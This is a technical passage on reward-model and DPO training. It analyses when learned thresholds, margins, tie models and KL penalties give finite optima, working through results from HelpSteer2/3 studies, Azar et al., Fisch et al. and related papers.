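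Those simulations used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms and one random seed. The expected loss of the ordinary estimate eventually rose, while the loss under iterative data smoothing kept falling. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose rewards were treated as the truth. Ordinary training overfitted after one or two epochs, whereas iterative data smoothing continued to improve. A policy trained on the ordinary reward began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed reward kept gaining it.

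Early stopping may explain part of this success. After each epoch, the team restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, because a bad set of soft labels could otherwise spoil later epochs. With κ = 0.7, the labels also move most of the way to the model's own predictions after one epoch, which leaves the model little to fit in later epochs.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the original labels and multiplies each pair's loss by the model's confidence in the label. With unlimited data, the true reward is a stable solution of this variant but not of the single-y process. In preliminary experiments, however, the variant did worse and overfitted. When the same response always wins a pair, the weight stays positive and approaches 1 as the reward gap widens, so the gap grows without bound, as it does under the ordinary loss.

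## Learned thresholds for graded preferences and ties

A label that records only which response won puts no upper limit on the reward gap. Many annotators also record how much better the winner was, and a label such as "slightly better" does limit the gap, because a very large gap would make that label unlikely.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) describes a public dataset of this kind. Annotators had to call one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could not declare a tie. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result to a grade from −3 to 3. About 22 percent of pairs received a grade of 0 because the annotators disagreed, for example when two slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

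### Grades as intervals of the reward gap

The ordered logit model, a standard tool for ordered categories, assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise and reports the interval in which the sum falls. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies it to reward models and learns the boundaries between intervals together with the reward. For the seven HelpSteer2 grades there are six learned thresholds, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃. There is no ζ₀, because grade 0 occupies the whole interval from ζ₋₁ to ζ₁. With ζ₄ = +∞ and ζ₋₄ = −∞, the probabilities at a reward gap g are

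- σ(ζₖ₊₁ − g) − σ(ζₖ − g) for a positive grade k,
- σ(ζ₁ − g) − σ(ζ₋₁ − g) for grade 0,
- σ(ζ₋ₖ − g) − σ(ζ₋ₖ₋₁ − g) for a negative grade −k.

The loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of its recorded grade.

The paper also tests an all-threshold loss, which treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds log(1 + exp(ζ − g)) for every threshold that the gap should exceed and log(1 + exp(g − ζ)) for every threshold it should stay below. The printed formula does not quite match the intervals above, because it gives grades 0 and 1 the same interval and puts an upper limit on grade 3 but no lower limit on grade −3. The discussion below assumes the version that matches those intervals.

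### Margins set by hand

Before learned thresholds, developers chose the values by hand. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model trained with the loss −log σ(g − m), where the margin m depends on the grade. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". These values fix a scale in advance, because under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of g = 3 means that 95 percent of annotators would choose the better response.

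However, a margin does not produce a finite minimizer. If one response always wins, the margin loss still falls as the gap g grows, and the gap becomes larger than it would without a margin. Under gradient flow from g = 0, a margin of 3 gives a gap of 9.90 at t = 1,000, compared with 6.90 under the ordinary loss. Margins also enlarge the gaps on disputed pairs. If three annotators call the first response "better" and one calls the second "better", a margin of 2 raises the loss-minimizing gap from 1.10 to 2.71.

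In Meta's experiments, the margin raised accuracy on pairs with a clear winner but also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, more so when the margin was larger. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, it scored 91.5 on RewardBench with or without the margin. Multiplying each pair's loss by its grade raised the score to 92.7. This weighting has the same effect as repeating the label, so unanimous pairs still have no finite best gap.

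A third heuristic replaces each grade with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent for the strongest. This is label smoothing with a different amount for each grade, and it does give finite gaps. The table compares the best reward gap for a single pair when that gap can vary freely. The thresholds in the last column are fixed at ±1, ±3 and ±5.

| Grade | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | Soft labels of 75%, 85%, 95% | Ordered logit |
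|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | none | 1.10 | 2 |
| Better | none | 1.73 | 4 |
| Much better | none | 2.94 | none |

Known margins can sometimes determine a prompt's noise scale. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let annotator noise vary between prompts and give each comparison the score (g − m)/q, where g is the reward gap, m is the margin and q is the prompt's noise scale. Without margins, doubling q and all the rewards leaves every score unchanged, so the scores cannot determine q. Suppose that, for one prompt, response A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. The first two reward gaps must add up to the third, so the first two scores minus the third equal −1/q, which determines q. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2 instead, they cancel as well, and q remains unknown.

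The theorem assumes the scores are known, but they can't be observed in real labels. It also requires at least two comparisons on the same prompt, and nearly every HelpSteer prompt has only one pair of responses. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found no prompt in HelpSteer2 that meets the condition, and 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3, a larger dataset with the same grades.

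### Scaling rewards and thresholds together

Learning the thresholds removes the need to choose margins, but it also removes the fixed scale. By Theorem 3.1 of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the loss has no finite minimizer if some reward and thresholds place every training pair's gap strictly inside the interval for its grade. Multiplying that reward and all the thresholds by any c > 1 lowers the loss, which tends to 0 as c grows.

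To prove this for the ordered logit loss, take a pair whose gap g lies between thresholds a and b. After scaling, its grade has probability

σ(c(b − g)) − σ(c(a − g)).

Since b − g is positive and a − g is negative, the first term rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0, so the probability rises towards 1. If a or b is infinite, its term is constant and the other still moves towards its limit. Every pair's loss therefore falls towards 0, which no finite parameters reach. The all-threshold loss does the same, because each of its terms has the form log(1 + exp(−cu)) with u > 0. The printed theorem indexes the positive grades differently from the model, but this does not affect the argument.

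When a pair is graded "better" and its gap of 4 lies between thresholds of 3 and 5, the probability of that grade is 0.46. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises the probability to 0.76, and multiplying them by five instead raises it to 0.987.

A misordered pair prevents this. If the same pair had a gap of 2, one unit below its interval, its loss would be 1.5 at the original scale, 2.1 after doubling and 5.0 after multiplying by five. For large c, its loss grows by about one for each unit of c. Scaling can reduce the loss on correctly ordered pairs by no more than their current total, so even one misordered pair eventually makes the overall loss rise. This rules out only one way of changing the parameters, and others may still lower the loss indefinitely, as in quasi-complete separation.

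### The top grade has no upper limit

The paper adds λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss and states that this ensures a finite optimum. However, the penalty does not include the reward model's parameters, and the claim is true for only some models.

The penalty works for ties and middle grades. When the interval has width w, the probability of the grade is highest with the gap at the midpoint, where it equals

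σ(w/2) − σ(−w/2) = tanh(w/4).

As the gap moves farther from the interval in either direction, the probability tends to 0 and the loss tends to infinity. So if the thresholds are bounded, these gaps stay bounded too.

The top grade has only a lower threshold. Its probability is 1 − σ(ζ₃ − g) = σ(g − ζ₃), so the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(g − ζ₃))).

This is the margin loss again, with ζ₃ as the margin, and it falls as g grows for any finite ζ₃. Suppose a dataset contains one "much better" pair whose gap the model can change without affecting any other pair. For any finite reward and thresholds, raising that gap by 1 while keeping the thresholds fixed lowers this pair's loss and leaves the penalty and every other loss unchanged. Therefore no finite reward and thresholds minimize the total loss, whatever the value of λ.

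Suppose the reward is linear and every tie and middle grade occurs in the data, and ignore parameters that affect no gap. The penalized loss then lacks a finite minimizer exactly when some change in the reward widens at least one top-graded gap in the winner's favour, narrows none, and leaves all tied and middle-graded gaps unchanged. This cannot happen if the feature differences of the tied and middle-graded pairs span the parameter space, because every change in the reward then alters at least one of their gaps.

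HelpSteer2 would probably pass this test with a linear reward on the 4,096 features of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. Ties and "slightly better" pairs make up 55 percent of the data, or about 4,800 of the 8,677 training pairs. A fully fine-tuned network can usually separate one top-graded pair from the rest, so the threshold penalty alone does not guarantee a finite minimizer. Adding an L2 penalty on all the model's parameters would guarantee one. The researchers tried weight decay on those parameters but left it out because they saw no improvement.

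Unused grades can also make threshold estimates infinite. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (Kosmidis, 2012) describes a wine-tasting study in which no wine from cold-crushed grapes received the highest bitterness rating. In a model that let temperature affect each threshold differently, the software reported convergence with a top threshold of 28.9 and a standard error of about 193,000, although the true estimate was infinite. The threshold penalty does cure this problem.

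An unused middle grade instead makes the thresholds on either side of it converge. The code for *Beyond Binary Preferences* sets the distance between neighbouring thresholds to exp(α), so α would go to minus infinity despite the penalty. A developer who discards ties but keeps an interval for them would create this situation, but it does little harm because the rewards need not diverge.

### Thresholds in training

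The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for eight epochs, with λ set to 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The best values of λ were between 0.1 and 5. The researchers report instability below 0.1, but the only lower value they list is 0.

Their detailed plots are for Llama on HelpSteer3. With λ = 0, the thresholds grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest, and the rewards of chosen and rejected responses also moved apart. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled early. With λ = 0.1, they stayed level for long stretches with jumps in between, and the researchers excluded checkpoints taken during the jumps. Under either penalty, the average rewards levelled off at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen training responses and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

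These plots confirm that the penalty greatly slows the joint growth of rewards and thresholds, but they can't establish that a finite minimizer exists. A diverging gap grows only logarithmically, the learning rate shrank during the run, and an average over all pairs can hide continued growth in the top grade.

The ordered logit loss with symmetric thresholds did best on the benchmarks among the learned-threshold methods. The table compares its average accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of the three heuristics in each setting. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and are robust to differences in style.

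| Training data and model | RewardBench, best heuristic | RewardBench, ordered logit | RM-Bench, best heuristic | RM-Bench, ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 | 76.8 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
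| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Ordered logit beats the best heuristic in seven of the twelve comparisons, and its average advantage over all twelve is 0.2 points. The best heuristic is a demanding standard because it was picked afterwards. Against the margin loss alone, the average advantage is 2.0 points. All runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

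The learned thresholds predicted grades better. On 448 test pairs, the jointly trained model came within one grade of the label 72.5 percent of the time. Thresholds fitted afterwards to the reward gaps of the frozen heuristic models reached at most 48.7 percent. That comparison somewhat favours joint training, because the later fit could move the thresholds but not rescale the gaps. The later fit also used gaps on the training pairs, which are larger than gaps on new pairs if the model has memorized its labels.

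### How much of the smaller error is scale

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the error margin is the amount by which it scores the worse response above the better one. In the paper's RewardBench results, the mean error margin was 3.827 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.501 for ordered logit, which is 87 percent lower. The researchers interpret this as better calibration.

Scale alone could account for nearly all of the difference in error margins between the two models. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.64 would lower that model's mean error margin to 0.501 without changing any rankings. Its largest errors would shrink from about 20 to about 2.6, close to the ordered logit model's largest errors of about 2.5. A difference in scale is also to be expected, because the Bradley-Terry model had no penalty to limit its rewards, while the ordered logit model had a penalty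 on its thresholds. In RLHF, a developer could get the same effect as dividing the rewards by multiplying β by 7.64.

Separating calibration from scale would require comparing the margins on misranked and correctly ranked pairs, or first rescaling both models on held-out labels. The paper reports neither. It does report that errors fell from 433 to 282, which rescaling could not achieve. These counts are puzzling, though, because 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks would mean 90.6 percent accuracy, but the benchmark results for this kind of model exceed 90 percent in only one of four categories. The counts may come from a different checkpoint.

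### Ties and order effects in older models

Statisticians met the same problem when they added parameters to the Bradley-Terry model for sports and taste tests. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper introduced a threshold for ties. In their model, the first item wins with probability σ(g − α), the second with probability σ(−g − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, identifies this as ordered logit with three grades and symmetric thresholds. The margin loss uses the same win probability, with α as the margin.

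The data must contain ties to determine α. Two equally good items tie with probability tanh(α/2), so if a share t of their comparisons end in ties, the best threshold is log((1 + t)/(1 − t)). This is 0.45 when 22 percent are ties and infinite when all are. With no ties it is 0, which the model excludes because α must be positive, so learning a margin from wins and losses alone would push it toward 0.

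Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, studies a version that adds a small fraction of a win in each direction to every compared pair. With these additions, Ford's condition holds whenever the comparisons connect all the items. The estimate is finite and unique exactly when they do and at least one comparison is a tie. The same holds for Roger Davidson's 1970 model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths. A single tie is enough for the estimate to exist, but the estimate may still be imprecise. The 2008 season of American professional football had only one tie, so the estimate of the tie parameter depends on that one game.

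The choice between the two models matters when developers discard ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining wins and losses still follow the Bradley-Terry model with the correct gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, fitting Bradley-Terry to them overestimates the gap, so with α = 1 a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.43. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes this kind of bias in reward models and proposes a correction. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both tie models to DPO.

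An order effect η models a tendency to favour the response shown first, or the home team in sports, by adding η to the gap in its favour. Estimating η requires annotators to see responses in both positions. Yan requires that, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in the first group appears first against an item in the second, and some item in the first group appears second against an item in the second.

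Adding the home-advantage parameter can also turn quasi-complete separation into complete separation. Butler and Whelan show this for the earlier example of two evenly matched pairs joined by a single comparison. Suppose the home team won all four games within the pairs and the visitors won the fifth, between the pairs. A large home advantage explains the first four results, and an even larger difference in strength explains the fifth. The total loss can then approach 0 instead of 4 log 2.

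### What the penalty and symmetry assume

The noise in the ordered logit model sets the unit of reward, so larger thresholds mean that annotators use the grades more consistently. Penalizing thresholds towards 0 therefore assumes that they use them inconsistently. Suppose there are only three grades, 22 percent of pairs are ties and each pair's reward gap can take any value. With the loss averaged over pairs, the best tie threshold is 0.71 for λ = 0.1 and 0.23 for λ = 1. From the same training labels, the model then predicts that new annotators regrading the tied pairs would call 34 percent of them ties in the first case and 12 percent in the second.

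How the code applies the penalty matters just as much. The objective in *Beyond Binary Preferences* adds the penalty once to the sum over all pairs, but the paper's algorithm adds it to the loss of every batch. In the three-grade example, adding the penalty once, with λ = 0.1, to a sum over 8,677 pairs gives a threshold of 7.2 instead of 0.71. Labeling a sample of pairs a second time would help a developer choose λ, as it would for an L2 penalty on the gaps.

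Using symmetric thresholds, with ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, assumes that annotators grade a pair the same way when the two responses swap places. The paper proves that this behaviour implies symmetric thresholds. At a gap of g, the probability of grade k or higher is σ(g − ζₖ). After the swap, the probability of grade −k or lower is σ(g + ζ₋ₖ). The behaviour makes these probabilities equal for every g, so ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ.

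In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses, the difference is real and symmetric thresholds are correct. If annotators favour whatever they read last, the model should include an order effect, which would shift all the thresholds by the same amount. Asymmetric thresholds allow for such a shift but scored lower in ten of the twelve benchmark comparisons. The researchers take this as a sign that preferences are symmetric. However, each setting was run with only one seed, and scores differed by up to eight points even though asymmetric thresholds add only three parameters, so unstable training is at least as likely an explanation.

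Both versions also assume that all annotators share the same thresholds. Cattelan notes that some people use only part of a scale, and that statisticians have fitted separate thresholds for different groups to allow for this.

Disagreement about grades, however, can keep the gap finite even when some annotators choose the top grade. If one annotator calls a response "much better" and another calls it "better", and the thresholds around "better" are 3 and 5, the loss is smallest at a gap of 5.2. The Bradley-Terry loss would have no finite minimizer here, because both annotators chose the same winner. Khorasani and colleagues found such cases in HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator at a time and looking at pairs on which the others agreed about the winner. Where the others' average strength was at least 2.5 out of 3, all 2,065 held-out votes favoured the same response, but the average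 strength was 2.8, so not everyone had chosen the top grade. Averaging and rounding the judgments, as HelpSteer2 does, turns many of these pairs into "much better" and discards the labels that would have kept their gaps finite.

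## Why the KL penalty in DPO does not keep its optimum finite

A developer who trains a separate reward model can limit its reward gaps before any policy uses them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that model, so the policy itself has the gap with no finite best value. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective with a KL penalty, but their derivation turns the penalty's coefficient, β, into a scale factor inside the logistic loss, where it cannot stop the gap from growing.

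### From penalty to scale factor

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where π₀ is the reference policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the reward gap. DPO replaces q with the policy π that is being trained. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

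h = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

The reward gap is then βh, and the loss on one comparison is

−log σ(βh) = log(1 + exp(−βh)).

This is the entire DPO loss. In the original objective, β multiplies a divergence that grows as the policy moves away from the reference, but here it multiplies h, and for any β > 0 the loss falls as h grows. The reference policy only determines where h starts, which is 0 when training begins from the reference.

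β still matters when annotators disagree. If a share p of them prefers the first response, the loss on that pair is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. With three out of four in agreement, the best policy multiplies the reference odds by about 59,000 at β = 0.1, by 3 at β = 1 and by 1.12 at β = 10. If all annotators agree, the numerator is infinite, and dividing it by β leaves it infinite.

### A preference of exactly 1

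*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to set out this problem in detail. Its argument has four premises.

1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap.
2. Because the optimal policy's odds grow as exp(gap/β), an infinite gap sends the rejected response's probability to 0, whatever the value of β.
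3. With few labels per pair, observed preferences are often exactly 1 even when the true preference is, say, 0.8.
4. DPO fits the policy to these observed preferences without first training a reward model, whose rewards would in practice stay finite.

The first two premises are mathematical results, though no finite parameters reach the limit. They also explain why Azar and colleagues say that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. Suppose a developer wants the policy's odds to be no more than three times the reference odds. Then β must be at least 1 if 75 percent of annotators agree, 4.2 if 99 percent agree and 6.3 if 99.9 percent agree. If they all agree, no finite β is large enough.

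The KL penalty in the original objective cannot offset an infinite reward gap because the divergence is bounded. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the KL divergence of any policy over them is at most log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty for never producing the rejected response is therefore at most 0.69β. If the reward gap is finite, the penalty does keep the rejected response's probability above 0, because the penalty's slope becomes infinite as that probability approaches 0.

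Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the function that turns preferences into rewards. They consider objectives that maximize the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to an alternative. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and two-stage training both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 50 to 60 percent increases this function about as much as raising it from 99 to 99.33 percent, and the function grows without limit as p approaches 1. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses Ψ(p) = p, which is bounded.

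Parameters shared between pairs can prevent the third premise from leading to an infinite gap, but in a fine-tuned language model they usually don't.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument only on small problems without prompts. In one, the data contained one comparison of each pair among three responses, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps of Adam. For every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produced A.

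Another test had 1,000 equally good responses, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 random comparisons, so the policy should have stayed uniform. DPO instead concentrated probability on a few responses that had won by chance, and the probabilities of some losing responses fell to about e⁻⁵⁷. Raising β barely helped. Ford's condition would predict this, because many responses only lose or only win. Each response appears in two comparisons on average, so about 230 of the 1,000 lose every comparison they are in, and about as many win every one. The failure comes from sparse data. In a version with 100 responses, DPO approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000.

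### Does an underfitted reward model protect two-stage training?

The fourth premise, from Azar and colleagues, is that two-stage training faces the same infinite optimal rewards but avoids them in practice because the reward model ends up underfitted. The policy then maximizes a finite reward, and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

They offer little evidence for this. They cite the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, which found that regularizing the reward model was important, but their own experiments do not include two-stage training. The common practice of training reward models for a single epoch fits their explanation. But Cohere's reward models heavily memorized their data, so whether a reward model underfits depends on how developers train it.

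Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) provide indirect support in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They trained policies to match the gaps between a separate reward model's scores. This method clearly beat DPO when the training data had a misleading bias towards short summaries, but only slightly on unbiased data. The result suggests that an explicit reward model helps, but it doesn't show that underfitting is the reason.

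A single labelled pair shows what the protection consists of. Under gradient flow with h as the only parameter, starting from 0, the implicit reward gap βh satisfies

βh + exp(βh) = β²t + 1.

The table compares the resulting h with the h from two-stage training. In two-stage training, the developer stops training the reward model at t = 1,000, when its gap is 6.90, and then trains the policy to its optimum.

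| β | DPO at t = 1,000 | DPO at t = 1,000,000 | Two-stage, reward stopped at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 457 | 690 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 92 | 69 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 0.69 |

The values in the last column are final because the policy has a finite optimum once the reward is fixed. At that optimum, h is exactly proportional to 1/β. Every DPO value keeps growing with further training, and Fisch and colleagues point out that β cannot change the limit that training approaches.

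But a DPO run that stops early can end up closer to the reference than two-stage training does. At β = 0.1 and t = 1,000, h is 21.8 for DPO and 69 for two-stage training. A finite reward can still produce an extreme policy, since h = 69 multiplies the reference odds by about 10³⁰. In this example, two-stage training gives a finite result because the reward model's training stops early. Developers can also stop DPO early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, but then they have to stop training the policy itself in time.

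In the column for t = 1,000, h first rises and then falls as β increases. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains this pattern by the two effects of β on training. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −βσ(−βh), so a small β slows training down, while a large β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller h. If training effectively ends when the size of this slope falls to some tolerance s, the final value is

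h = (1/β) log(β/s − 1).

For β ≤ 2s, the slope starts within the tolerance, so the policy never moves. The final h is largest when β is about 4.6s and shrinks for larger β.

Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. The per-token KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but at very small β the policy hardly left the reference. The best-fitting value of s was about 0.0006. Adam partly hides the effect because it rescales gradients, but Kruzhilov found that the policy also moved less under a variant of Adam when β was very small.

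These results complicate the usual view that β controls distance from the reference, but they also explain why it often seems to. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model with several values of β and used 32 sampled responses per test prompt to estimate the divergence. Larger values of β gave smaller divergences, as the formula predicts for any β above the peak. So β affects where a finite run ends, even though it cannot give the loss a finite minimizer.

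DPO's loss is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because it depends on β and h only through their product. A loss of 0.127 means βh = 2, so h is 20 when β = 0.1 and 2 when β = 1. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

### Infinitely many limits

An infinite gap determines less about the final policy than one might think. Fisch and colleagues study a dataset of n pairs with no prompts, in which no response appears more than once and every response has its own parameter. Their Proposition 1 states that for every pair and any β > 0, the ratio

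π(y⁺)π₀(y⁻) / (π(y⁻)π₀(y⁺))

tends to infinity at every global minimizer of the DPO loss. The proof is short. Because the pairs share no responses, training can adjust each gap separately, and the loss on each pair falls towards 0 as its gap grows.

Corollary 1 describes the limits when the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is a global minimizer exactly when it gives zero probability to every rejected response and positive probability to every preferred one. The corollary does not specify how the policy divides its probability among the preferred responses and responses outside the dataset.

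"Global minimizer" here includes policies that a softmax policy can only approach as its parameters go to infinity. A softmax policy with finite parameters gives every response a positive probability, so every gap is finite and the loss is above 0. Since the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0, it has no finite minimizer.

Suppose there are five responses, A to E, equally likely under the reference policy. Annotators prefer A to B and C to D, and never see E. Each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. The table shows two ways to lower the loss, where k is a large number.

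| Policy | A and C | B and D | E | Probability of E as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0 | −k | 0 | tends to 1/3 |
| Concentrated on E | −10 | −10 − k | 0 | tends to 0.9999 |

Both policies have h = k for both pairs, so their losses are identical for every k and tend to 0 as k grows. In the limit, the first policy divides the probability evenly among A, C and E, while the second gives A and C less than 0.01 percent combined. Replacing −10 with a low enough number brings the second policy's limiting probability of E as close to 1 as one likes. The DPO loss is the same for both policies even if E is gibberish.

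The loss therefore has no finite minimizer, because lowering B and D relative to A and C always reduces the loss. A separate defect is that it has infinitely many equally good limits, because the comparisons only concern the gap within each pair. A policy over five responses has four degrees of freedom, and the two gaps account for only two of them. If some annotators preferred B and D, both gaps would have finite best values, but the loss would still not determine the probability of E. Conversely, in Azar and colleagues' three-response test, no finite minimizer exists but there is only one limit, because A is preferred to both other responses.

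The corollary shows which policies the loss permits, but not which of them training produces. In the five-response example, gradient descent from the reference raises the parameters of A and C, lowers those of B and D by the same amount and leaves E's unchanged. The probabilities of A and C each approach one half, and E's approaches zero. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so an update that makes a rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely, and this often happens in practice.

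Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because preference data usually contain one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. The DPO loss has no finite minimizer whenever the model can push every rejected response's probability towards 0 while keeping every preferred response's probability above some fixed positive level, which does not require a separate parameter for each response.

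### The same loss from a weaker penalty

Deriving DPO from an objective with a KL penalty does not prove that DPO enforces the penalty, since Asadi and colleagues derive the same loss from a different objective. Their penalty covers only S, the set of responses to the prompt that appear in the dataset:

(average of r(y) when y comes from π) − β × (sum over y in S of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))).

To find the optimum, they set the derivative for each response to zero, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to 1. For every response in S this gives

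r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + μ = 0.

Subtracting the equation for one response in S from that for another cancels μ and the additive constant β. The reward gap then equals β times the difference in log-ratios, which is the relation behind DPO. Substituting this relation into the Bradley-Terry model gives the standard DPO loss, as their Lemma 3.1 states.

The two objectives nevertheless have different optimal policies. Suppose three responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and only two of them are in the dataset. Under the full KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference, which gives each response a probability of one third. Under the restricted penalty, the optimal policy gives the two responses in the dataset 12.3 percent each and the third 75.5 percent. Under either policy, the two responses in the dataset have the same log-ratio as each other, so the DPO loss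 is the same for both policies.

The restricted penalty favors the third response because the penalty, unlike a KL divergence, can be negative. In this example it is −0.245, so it rewards moving probability to responses outside the dataset. Asadi and colleagues use this to explain why preferred responses lose probability under DPO. However, their lemma proves only that the DPO loss is compatible with both problems, not that DPO training solves the restricted one. The loss therefore cannot guarantee that the model will behave like the solution to either problem outside the dataset.

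Other divergences lead to similar derivations. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the logarithm with the derivative of the function f that defines the divergence. The proof requires this derivative to tend to minus infinity as π(y)/π₀(y) tends to 0, as it does for the KL penalty. This keeps the probability of every response in the dataset positive at the optimum. But the proof assumes a given finite reward, and minimizing the resulting loss on unanimous labels can again require an infinite reward.

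### When DPO and two-stage training agree

DPO and two-stage training still have the same optimum under certain conditions on the preferences, the coverage of the data and the model class.

Azar and colleagues show that preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, although the original derivation suggests they must. The Bradley-Terry loss only needs to have a minimizer. Every reward has an optimal policy, every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is optimal for some reward, and the policy's DPO loss equals that reward's Bradley-Terry loss. So if a reward minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss. They assume a minimizer explicitly to exclude infinite rewards. If there is none, the two losses still have the same infimum, but neither attains it.

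Some theoretical work excludes infinite values by restricting the policy class instead. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which gives finite-sample guarantees for a cautious version of DPO, considers policies for which all relevant log-ratios are finite. This condition alone doesn't ensure that a minimizer exists. If the reference gives every response a positive probability, every softmax policy with finite parameters meets the condition, including all the policies in the five-response example. Applying the same finite bound to the log-ratios of all policies in the class would prevent the divergence.

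The coverage condition requires the comparisons to link all the responses the policy can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, of which annotators compare only two. Their loss and DPO's both fix the odds between those two but leave the third response's probability free. In two-stage training, the reward model also has no data on the third response, but it assigns that response some finite reward, and the full KL penalty then applies to it. DPO and two-stage training still share the same set of optima, but they can reach different ones.

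No dataset can give a language model this kind of coverage, because the model has far more possible responses than any dataset contains. Song and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which the implicit reward is close to the true one but the policy is far from the reference in KL divergence. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output such a policy.

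Gopalan and colleagues' criticism of DPO concerns the policy class and applies even with perfect coverage and unlimited data. The closed-form policy behind DPO is optimal among all distributions, but a real model can represent only some of them. DPO finds the true optimum if the policy class is unrestricted or contains a policy whose implicit reward matches the true reward. Otherwise, they show, it finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

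They illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, after subtracting a constant. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the responses with rewards 1 and 0, DPO matches their reward gap of 1 by setting βθ = 1.

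At β = 10 this gives θ = 0.1, which makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward to 0.968. Maximizing the true reward with a KL penalty over the same class gives θ of about −0.05 and an average reward of 1.017. DPO's minimizer is finite here, but the resulting policy is worse than the reference. A remedy that only bounds the gap would not fix this.

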